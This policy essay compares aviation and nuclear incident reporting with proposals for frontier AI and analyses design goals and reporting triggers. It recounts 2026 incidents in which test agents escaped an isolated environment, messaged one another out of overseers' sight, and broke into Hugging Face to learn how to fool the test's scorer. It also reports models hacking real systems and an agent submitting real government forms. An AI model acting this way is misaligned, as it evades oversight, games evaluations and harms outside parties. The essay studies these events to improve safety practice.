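# Aviation and nuclear incident reporting as models for frontier AI

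## Where the aviation and nuclear systems came from, and the AI incidents of 2026

Incident reporting is the practice of recording what went wrong, or almost went wrong, in a hazardous activity and reporting it to someone who can help prevent a repeat. A report usually gives the time and place, the sequence of events, what the people involved believed was happening, and what they think caused it. Airlines and nuclear power stations have done this for about half a century. Governments and companies are now setting up similar systems for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and advocates often cite both industries as precedents.

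Aviation's best-known reporting scheme is voluntary. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs. Nuclear reporting is compulsory, and a US plant must send a written "licensee event report" to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses and inspects it, after any event on a set list. Each industry reworked its reporting arrangements after a disaster, and in both cases some people had already seen a milder version of the same event.

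### Accidents, incidents and near misses

In aviation, an accident is an event that kills or seriously injures someone, or badly damages the aircraft. "Incident" is a broader term for any event in which a system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. It includes accidents, but most incidents are much less serious. (Aviation law uses the word more narrowly, for events that fall short of an accident.) A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both an incident and a near miss, as when an airliner sinks below its safe altitude but still clears a hilltop.

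Most reports concern minor incidents. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes flying briefly into restricted airspace over California. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and Accascina heard it as permission to enter. Nothing came of it, but Accascina reported it to ASRS because the same garbled phrase could recur on a busier day.

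The distinction between accidents and incidents also determines where a report goes. ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first three months. Twelve concerned accidents, and NASA forwarded them to the government's accident investigators and the aviation regulator (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*). Near misses need their own reporting system partly because accident investigators do not respond to them. They are also useful to study because the people involved are alive to explain what they were thinking.

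### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 was flying from Indianapolis to Washington by way of Columbus. High crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National Airport, so the flight diverted to Dulles. At 11:10 a.m. it struck the western slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, about 25 nautical miles short of the runway. All 85 passengers and seven crew members died.

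The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but has no power to regulate, found nothing wrong with the aircraft. The captain and the controllers had interpreted an approach clearance differently. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), a controller cleared the flight for its approach when it was 44 miles out, without giving an altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only much closer in, past a navigation point at Round Hill. He noticed a higher minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart and discussed it with the crew, but decided that the clearance allowed the descent. The controllers believed that a flight in this position was responsible for staying clear of the ground.

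About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. The accident report does not name the airline, but NASA later identified it as United. The crew descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, missed the mountain, landed normally, and realised their mistake only when they reviewed the approach on the ground. They reported it through a programme United had begun that January, which let pilots report safety problems to the company anonymously and without punishment.

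United's representative then contacted the control tower at Dulles, which belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that regulates US aviation and can punish violations. The representative came away believing that controllers would in future issue this clearance at about 30 miles and would watch the flights on radar when their other duties allowed. The airline also had several of its pilots read the chart, and all of them read it correctly. It therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. It sent its own crews a notice warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally put them on their own. Other airlines' crews never saw the notice because, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains, no system existed for passing such details between carriers.

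The common account, in which the warning stayed inside United, is nearly right but understates the regulator's part. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, went further in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). She said that United had told the FAA about the confusion, and that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". The NTSB's account, written within a year of the crash, includes only the contact with the tower and no recommendation. It probably deserves more weight than a recollection decades later.

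Contemporary records show, though, that the FAA had been warned about the wider problem before the crash. The US Air Force had questioned the agency's approach procedures in 1967. In July 1970 TWA, whose Flight 514 later crashed, wrote to the FAA that unclear clearances were potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study. That December it sent controllers an internal notice about the misunderstanding, but it cancelled the notice the following June. At the hearing after the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known pilots might misread the phrase. The NTSB rejected that testimony and listed the agency's failure to act in time as a contributing factor in the crash.

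The hearing also revealed that the FAA had no formal way for pilots or controllers to report a dangerous procedure. Witnesses said that people kept such dangers to themselves for fear of punishment.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partly melted on 28 March 1979 and was ruined. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* ranks this as the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, but reports that the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health. An earlier edition adds that the accident caused no deaths or injuries.

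In a reactor of this kind, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core, and a tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady. That morning the pressure rose and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as designed. When the pressure dropped, the valve stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

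When this valve sticks open, the pressure falls but the water level in the pressurizer rises, so a reactor that is losing coolant looks overfull on the instruments. The operators had been trained to be wary of an overfull pressurizer, so they cut the emergency water supply, which had come on automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core boiled dry and overheated. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

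Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The relief valve stuck, the pressure fell, the water level rose, and the operators interfered with the emergency water. Davis-Besse was running at only 9 per cent power, and after about 20 minutes its operators shut a second valve that stopped the leak. The plant suffered no serious consequences.

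Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated the event, and several people saw what it meant. More than a year before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer wrote that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. A senior engineer at the company asked it to give operators more precise instructions, but the request got lost between departments. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this error again. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, independently worked out why the water level could rise while pressure fell. He sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to reply. The NRC also had the analysis. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told the utilities that ran the reactors what their operators should do.

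The manufacturer had also not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors before the accident. One of those failures happened at Three Mile Island's second reactor, about a year before the meltdown. The plant responded by installing an indicator light in the control room, and that light misled the operators in March 1979. So a plant can act on its own warning and still draw the wrong lesson, which is one argument for letting outsiders with experience of other plants look at what happened.

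### What the two failures had in common

In each case one organisation had information that another needed. United's pilots had a notice about the Dulles approach that TWA's pilots lacked. Babcock & Wilcox knew how operators were likely to misread a stuck valve, but the operators at Three Mile Island were unaware of the problem. No one was responsible for passing the warnings on, and nobody seems to have withheld them for competitive advantage.

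Advocates of reporting less often mention that some of the warnings did reach a regulator. The FAA had letters from the Air Force and TWA, and the NRC had analyses from one of its own officials and from the Tennessee Valley Authority. More reports would not have helped much unless somebody had sorted them, recognised the dangerous ones and passed the lesson on to the people at the controls. In fairness to the regulators, a memo that looks unmistakable after a disaster may have arrived among hundreds of others, which is a reason to have staff whose job is to read them.

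The FAA opened its own reporting programme in May 1975, but according to AOPA it had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union had objected that the agency that punishes pilots could not also be the one they report their mistakes to. In August 1975 the FAA signed an agreement with NASA, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976, with NASA as the neutral party between the people who report and the regulator. In the nuclear industry, the NRC tightened its oversight. In 1979, according to the US Department of Energy, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body for peer review and shared lessons.

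### The break-in at Hugging Face

The AI industry had its own formative incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never intended to release, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, meaning that they worked through long tasks by issuing commands to a computer and acting on the results. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had isolated the test environment from the internet. The agents escaped that environment and, while trying to do well on the test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use.

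OpenAI's technical report dates the first signs to May, two months earlier, when agents in training runs began using a shared internal software service to leave one another notes. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it, and around the same time an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

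On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the service. Responders looked again the next day, found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw involved to JFrog, which makes the software. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant.

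On 8 July agents reached the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Outside investigators later counted about 700 agents involved. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

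Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its own detection system flagged. Its staff used AI to work through more than 17,000 logged events and established that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire attack. The company told law enforcement and published what it knew on 16 July, but it did not know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. It did not mention the possibility that the agents had escaped from a developer's test.

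OpenAI read the announcement and got in touch on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected any OpenAI data.

Two days later OpenAI had another alert, this time about agents gaining access to its own internal systems. The agents were able to read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, according to Axios. Nothing at first connected the alert with Hugging Face. But on 20 July OpenAI's responders found login credentials for Hugging Face in files that agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. Willison (2026) observed in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this exchange was when OpenAI realised the two breaches were the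 same incident. OpenAI made its part public on 21 July.

For a week, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, while OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, held the records but did not know what was in them. The case only partly resembles Dulles and Davis-Besse. United and the Ohio plant had near misses that might have warned somebody else, whereas OpenAI's warnings in May, June and early July came from inside the company that later had the incident. They are more like the valve that had already stuck once at Three Mile Island. Even a perfect system for sharing reports between companies would have done little about the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, though it might have shortened the week of confusion in July. The discovery depended on agents setting off an alarm in OpenAI's own network, in activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the events that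 led to the Hugging Face attack.

The July 2026 incident also moved too quickly for even a candid written report to stop it. Six weeks passed between United's near miss and the crash of Flight 514, and eighteen months between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. The agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to having administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A report would have been useful earlier, after the events of May or June, or later, to other developers running similar tests.

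OpenAI also notified the European Union's AI Office, although Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that it remains unclear whether any law required it to.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, in which their models had broken into real systems during tests before release. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. In another OpenAI incident, an agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Australia's public health insurer, Medicare. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings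 without waiting for the internal investigation to finish.

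## Deciding what the reports are for

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents passing notes to one another and advised letting the test continue. Readers who want to learn from that decision may want a report to explain what information the staff had, how they interpreted the notes, and what would have changed their minds. Readers who want to hold somebody accountable may want to know who was responsible, whether the company broke a rule, and what it should now have to do. Anyone designing a reporting system has to decide early which of these purposes it will serve, because a system that suits one group of readers tends to frustrate the other.

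### Why learning and accountability pull apart

Learning from an incident depends on details that only the people involved can supply, and many of them are embarrassing. A useful account of the 27 June decision might include an admission that someone assumed the notes were harmless and didn't check. An engineer who fears dismissal will leave that out, and a company that expects a lawsuit will have its lawyers edit the account. Near misses are the most likely to go unreported, since outsiders may never hear of them and there is no penalty for keeping quiet. The FAA's reporting programme failed in 1975 for much the same reason.

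Accountability needs nearly the reverse, because investigators have to know which company was involved and have records to check its account against. They cannot rely on voluntary reports, since those with the most to hide are the least likely to come forward. If the body receiving a report removes the names to protect the reporter, nobody can later use that report to show that a company knew of a danger.

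The conflict comes mainly from using honest reports as evidence for fines, not from making reporting mandatory. A regulator can require companies to report and penalise them for failing to, while still treating the events they disclose leniently.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They concluded that one system can in theory serve both learning and accountability, but that such systems are rare in practice because the two goals often require opposite designs. They suggest building several systems with one goal each. Their claim of rarity is a judgement rather than a count, since they chose systems from industries where reporting was already well established. Still, their reasoning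 fits the FAA's experience before NASA took over the reports.

### Seven design choices

The goal is the first of seven dimensions that Wei and Heim use to describe any reporting system. The full set is:

- the policy goal, either learning or accountability;
- who submits reports and who receives them, which can include users, victims, employees, companies, outside researchers and governments;
- the type of incident, which may concern safety, people's rights or security;
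- how far the risk has materialised, from a hazard through to actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or a legal duty;
- whether the reporter's identity is open, confidential or wholly anonymous;
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, publishing it, auditing the company or taking regulatory action.

The fourth dimension has four steps, which the Hugging Face attack illustrates. The flaw in OpenAI's internal software service was a hazard, a dangerous condition in a system. Wei and Heim would call the flawed service with agents running alongside it a "situation". The agents' first trips onto the internet in May look like near misses, because OpenAI has described no harm to outsiders from them. The break-in in July was a harm event. A system for learning should cover events from May or earlier, while one built only to assign blame could start with the July break-in,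 when there was a victim.

The choice of who receives incident reports depends on whether the reports are confidential and whether they are mandatory. A confidential system needs a recipient whom reporters trust, and a duty to report needs a recipient who can enforce it. Advocates of AI incident reporting often disagree because they start with different goals and then choose the precedent that fits.

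### The case for a voluntary system

In 2023 Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued that AI needed a near-miss reporting system modelled on aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive one. Existing catalogues of AI incidents drew on media reports, so they recorded harm after the fact and did not prevent it. Near misses rarely make the news, and a system's developers and users may be the only people who know that something almost went wrong. Shrishak wanted to give them a reason to share what had stopped it.

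The next year, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, published a more detailed plan, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024). It proposed a national hub to which companies, researchers and members of the public could report voluntarily. The hub would be at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not enforce rules. NIST would be an intermediary between AI companies and their regulators, much as NASA is between pilots and the FAA. Those reporting could choose to identify themselves only to the hub's staff. Companies that let the hub share redacted versions of their reports would get fuller or earlier access to everyone else's. *Message Incoming* estimated the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year.

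*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo Robusto wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the same case. Robusto also helped write the earlier plan, so the two documents are effectively the same proposal from two sponsors.

The comparison with ASRS is loose. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA is one person describing an event from the cockpit, while the AI hub would also take reports from companies, which have shareholders, competitors and legal departments. Croxton and colleagues expect companies to report partly to earn favour with enforcement agencies, but an agency cannot favour a company without knowing that it reported. They also suggest that the hub's staff might pass incidents to the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission, while taking care to limit retribution. That possibility would probably lead a cautious company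 lawyer to advise against reporting.

The choice of NIST has also become harder to defend. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, and in November 2026 staff at that department's centre for AI safety were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence. People will not submit confidential reports unless they believe the recipient is neutral, so these concerns could discourage reporting to NIST even if it would handle the reports properly.

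Meanwhile, the White House has begun building a different kind of reporting system. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form during a test. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary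 practices for handling them. As a senior defence official, Michael is far less neutral than NASA, which has no stake in the outcome.

### The case for compulsion

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) starts from the most extreme dangers, including cyberattacks on power grids, engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. Voluntary reports would offer little protection against these, so Ortega proposes a legal duty in three stages.

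Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The case would consist of specific claims, each supported by evidence. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically able person with no security training find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, even if it had hurt nobody. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response. Afterwards the agency would investigate the cause, with extensive access to the model. It could then order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards, including those that had not had the incident.

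The last power addresses the failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse. But Ortega's duty would not have covered most of what happened at OpenAI in 2026, because it applies to models already released to the public, and the Hugging Face attack came out of an internal test. Ortega acknowledges that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too.

Ortega argues that frontier AI belongs with nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research as a "security-critical" sector, one whose worst accidents or attacks could kill thousands of people within months, and that the rules in those sectors are therefore promising templates. The nuclear figures support the grouping. A 1975 study for the NRC put the upper bound for a reactor disaster at 3,000 early deaths and up to 60,000 later ones from cancer. Aviation fits less well. The worst accident Ortega cites, the 1977 collision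 at Tenerife, killed 583 people. The figure in the thousands comes from the attacks of 11 September 2001, which reports of errors such as garbled radio calls would not have prevented. More importantly, two industries can have equally severe worst cases and still need different reporting rules. Reporting depends more on whether staff can recognise a dangerous event and whether a lesson from one site applies at another.

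Ortega also draws on aviation for compulsory measures, citing NTSB investigations and the rules the FAA makes after accidents. Shrishak and Croxton's group cite aviation for voluntary, confidential reporting. Both descriptions are accurate because US aviation has a confidential reporting channel and a separate regulator that can punish. "The aviation model" can therefore refer to either or both.

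*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal published in November, borrows from nuclear regulation more directly. It would have federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and would place federal examiners inside the leading developers. Reports play a small part in the scheme. Only defence contractors would have an explicit duty to disclose significant incidents, though any company that knowingly concealed serious risks could face penalties. The proposal firmly favours accountability and criticises the present arrangement because nobody has to answer for a string of near misses.

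### Combining the two

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes combining three types of reporting: compulsory reports from companies for specified incidents, voluntary reports for incidents the law doesn't cover, and a simple way for the public and journalists to report. All three would classify incidents in the same way, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant ones. The paper argues that each type of reporting has weaknesses when used alone. In healthcare, CSET found that voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared. In cybersecurity, the US government had begun with voluntary standards and moved towards mandates.

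There is some evidence that several reporting channels together catch more incidents than a single channel. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91 per cent of them. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the database and added information to another 7 per cent that had also come from elsewhere. Wildlife collisions are an easy case, though, because pilots have little reason to conceal them.

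*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a voluntary route and a regulatory one, which governments and companies could take at different times. Under the voluntary route, developers might pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. The regulatory route would protect them from legal liability arising from what they reported.

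The Hugging Face attack tested the mixed approach. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara published by the non-profit research organisation GovAI, used the case to identify gaps in existing law. California officials had said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for compulsory reporting. EU rules did not require an outside investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public had learned of the summer's incidents from the companies involved, their victims, independent researchers and government evaluators.

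Kara makes seven recommendations. The first two would extend the legal duty to report to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's trouble in May and June might then have become reportable before anyone outside the company was hurt. The third is independent investigation of events that are serious enough, including near misses. The fourth is more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source, which would have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner. The fifth would specify which records developers have to keep. The sixth is a trial of safe harbours, which are legal promises to reduce penalties for those who report early and candidly. The seventh would require developers to plan how to fix the failure, have someone check that they had fixed it, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

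Six of the seven can serve learning and accountability at once. A preserved log, for example, helps an engineer find a cause and a regulator establish a breach. The safe harbour puts the two goals in conflict, because every protection for a candid company is a penalty that a regulator gives up. Kara recommends only a pilot, which seems about right because so little is known about how AI companies would respond. GovAI's package looks like the most useful of the proposals, largely because GovAI starts from a particular failure and considers which rule would have changed it.

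### Why optimists and pessimists both want reports

People who disagree about alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what their developers intend) still call for incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make the largest developers report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. A congressional press release, *What They're Saying*, describes a broad coalition in favour of the bill. A press release is unlikely to quote a bill's critics, but broad support is plausible because people can want the same reports for incompatible reasons.

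Moderates expect alignment to go wrong in ways that developers can notice and correct. Each failure then shows where to improve the next model, the monitoring or the law. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes a version of this view, recommending basic safeguards now, "learning from experience, and strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". OpenAI has an interest in a policy that lets development continue while people learn, although the document also supports pacing the most advanced work.

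Pessimists think that developers may not be able to control systems much more capable than today's, and they value reports mainly as evidence. A dated record of AI agents escaping their limits, confirmed by the company that built them, is harder to dismiss as speculation than a prediction that they will escape. Enough of these records might persuade a government to halt development.

Politicians, who need not be pessimists, have already used incidents in this way. Two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, members of the House introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026) connected the bill to the attack in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would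 need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists compulsory incident reporting and a "power to stop" next to each other among the gaps in regulation.

The same summer's events seem to have influenced Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had asked for a voluntary and confidential hub in an earlier memo. In September 2026 it joined other groups in a letter to Senate leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories cited the wave of incidents and said companies had not been fully transparent about them. They consider an existential danger to humanity plausible, and they asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. The letter does not rule out a confidential hub, but the emphasis has shifted from learning to accountability.

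Pessimists also object to the whole comparison with aviation and nuclear power, because learning from a failure requires surviving it. After the crash of Flight 514, people were still around to rewrite the approach procedures. If an AI system killed everyone or irreversibly took control, there would be no investigation afterwards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* makes a related but milder argument. It favours examiners inside companies because once an incident occurs, it is too late to prevent the harm.

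One reply is that people do survive near misses, and there were many in 2026. The harmless event at Davis-Besse revealed almost everything that the operators at Three Mile Island needed to know. But the two plants had similar reactors, and a stuck valve had the same physical effects in both. A much more capable AI system might fail in ways its predecessors never did, or hide the signs that revealed their failures. The disagreement is therefore about whether small failures resemble the large one that people fear. The OpenAI case partly supports both sides, because the agents left clear traces for weeks but the people who saw them did not understand what they meant.

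Reporting will therefore not settle the argument between moderates and pessimists unless both sides agree beforehand on what kind of event, or how many, would justify a halt. Suppose developers report a dozen escapes from test environments in a year and fix the cause of each. A moderate will conclude that the system works, while a pessimist will count a dozen warnings. Ortega's national security case would help somewhat, because developers would have to write down their safety claims before anyone knew which events would undermine them.

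### How far the nuclear comparison can go

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and examines what such comparisons are good for. The works cover the early years of the technology, international security, treaties and international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics often object that the two fields are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably.

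Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the critics overlook several uses of the analogy. Only copying a policy directly requires the two fields to be closely alike. The analogy can also provide concepts for describing a problem, persuade policymakers to take ambitious proposals seriously, and help identify policies that are unlikely to work. It is useful, for example, to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

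Some of the criticism applies more to arms control than to incident reporting. A nuclear power station, unlike a warhead, is a civilian business with operators, customers and a regulator, and in those respects it resembles an AI company. The speed and generality of AI are more serious obstacles, because a regulator has to know what a dangerous event looks like before adding it to a list of reportable events. The comparison with aviation needs the same caution. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, aviation owes its safety record to the systematic study of past failures, but AI differs from aviation in important respects.

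Ortega's proposal needs the most support under Hatz's standard, because it justifies each component by its similarity to an existing rule in another sector. Shrishak's needs less, because it uses aviation as a guide for a new system.

### What each goal requires

The table lists evidence for a halt as a separate goal because it requires both named developers, as accountability does, and early warnings, as learning does.

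| Goal | What people report | Reporter's identity | Who receives it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Near misses and small failures, with candid explanations | Confidential | A trusted body that cannot punish | Analysts find the cause and tell other developers |
| Accountability | Serious harms and broken rules, under a legal duty | Company named | A regulator that can check the account | The company corrects the fault or faces a penalty |
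| Evidence for a halt | Signs of lost control, including in training and internal use, under a legal duty | Developer and model named | An authority with the power to stop work | Officials compare the event with limits set in advance |

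## Defining an event that must be reported

A legal duty to report needs a trigger, which is a written description of the events that must be reported. The people applying it are often handling the event at the same time, so they need to be able to tell within minutes whether the trigger covers it. US nuclear regulators and accident investigators have spent decades writing and revising their triggers. The AI laws are new, and the incidents of 2026 were the first serious test of their wording.

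### The nuclear list

US nuclear plants report under two rules, one for telephone calls and the other for written reports. Under eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the government's online text of the telephone rule (10 CFR 50.72), a plant that declares an emergency must call the NRC within an hour. Lesser events have their own deadlines:

- **One hour:** operators depart from the plant's technical specifications because an emergency leaves them no better choice.
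- **Four hours:** the technical specifications force the plant to start shutting down; emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or should have; the protection system trips a running reactor; or the plant plans a news release or tells another agency about a safety matter.
- **Eight hours:** a main safety barrier is seriously degraded; the plant is in a condition that nobody analysed in advance and that significantly reduces safety; certain safety systems start up; a fault could have disabled a vital safety function; a contaminated person goes to hospital; or the plant loses much of its ability to assess an emergency or call for help.

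Technical specifications are the operating limits in a plant's licence, such as how much coolant may leak and which pumps must be in working order.

Much of the rule's value is in its detailed wording. A plant must report when emergency cooling "should have" come on but didn't, as well as when it did. It must also report a fault that could have disabled a safety function, even if nobody needed that function at the time, so the rule covers near misses. But a plant need not report a single broken component under that heading if a working backup in the same system could have done the job. It also need not report that a safety system started during a test if the start was part of the test plan.

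Written reports fall under 10 CFR 50.73, *Licensee event report system* (eCFR), which gives plants 60 days from discovery to file. Its list of events overlaps with the telephone list and adds some that matter more to engineers than to emergency staff, such as a single cause that disables equipment in several safety systems. The duty to report applies at any power level and however minor the part that started the event. This would have covered the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, which was running at low power.

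The report must make sense to a knowledgeable reader who has never seen the plant. It must describe how each failure was discovered and, if known, its cause. It must also identify the manufacturer and model of each failed component, and mention any similar events the licensee knows of at the same plant. If plants had filed such reports in the 1970s, it would have been easier to connect the failures of the nine relief valves that stuck open before the Three Mile Island accident.

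### What the NRC has cut

The NRC has trimmed these lists more than once. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) reduced or dropped reporting of events with little or no safety significance. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to stop requiring telephone reports of events short of an emergency.

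The NRC staff would not go that far. Furstenau (2024), in *Proposed Rule*, asked the commissioners to abolish six of the triggers for telephone reports, arguing that these reports were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action from the NRC, or would reach it in other ways. The staff estimated the net saving at roughly $4 million over the lifetime of the rule, which is small for an industry of this size. One staff member formally objected that the change would make the agency less open and shift work onto the NRC inspectors stationed at plants. Another proposed keeping four of the six triggers and allowing more time for some of the calls. The staff also acknowledged in a paper to the commissioners that cutting some notifications could leave the agency unacceptably less aware of significant events.

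In February 2026, the NRC stopped enforcing five of the six triggers. Pham (2026), in *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002, Enforcement Discretion Not to Cite Certain Violations*, told inspectors not to cite plants for failing to make the calls those triggers require, and pointed to recent executive actions on reducing burdens for energy producers. The waiver was to last until 23 November 2026 or until new rules removed the triggers, whichever came first. The July 2026 text of the regulation still contained all five.

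In July, *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum 2026-001, Enforcement Discretion Not to Cite Certain Violations* (Groom, 2026) added a narrow waiver for cases involving certain electrical circuit breakers. In September, the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The agency has also created a separate licensing route, Part 53. Its final rule dates to 30 March, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Plants that use this route have their own rule for reporting events by telephone (eCFR, *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*).

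One of the five waived triggers is the flow of emergency cooling water into the reactor, which happened at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. The waiver matters less than it might seem to, because such an event would normally also trip the reactor, which still requires a call within four hours, and the written report is still required. Davis-Besse happened eighteen months before Three Mile Island, so a report within 60 days would have been early enough if somebody had acted on it.

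The NRC could make these cuts with some confidence because it had decades of reports and knew which ones its staff had used. A regulator that starts with a very short list of reportable events has no reports on the events it left out.

### The aviation list

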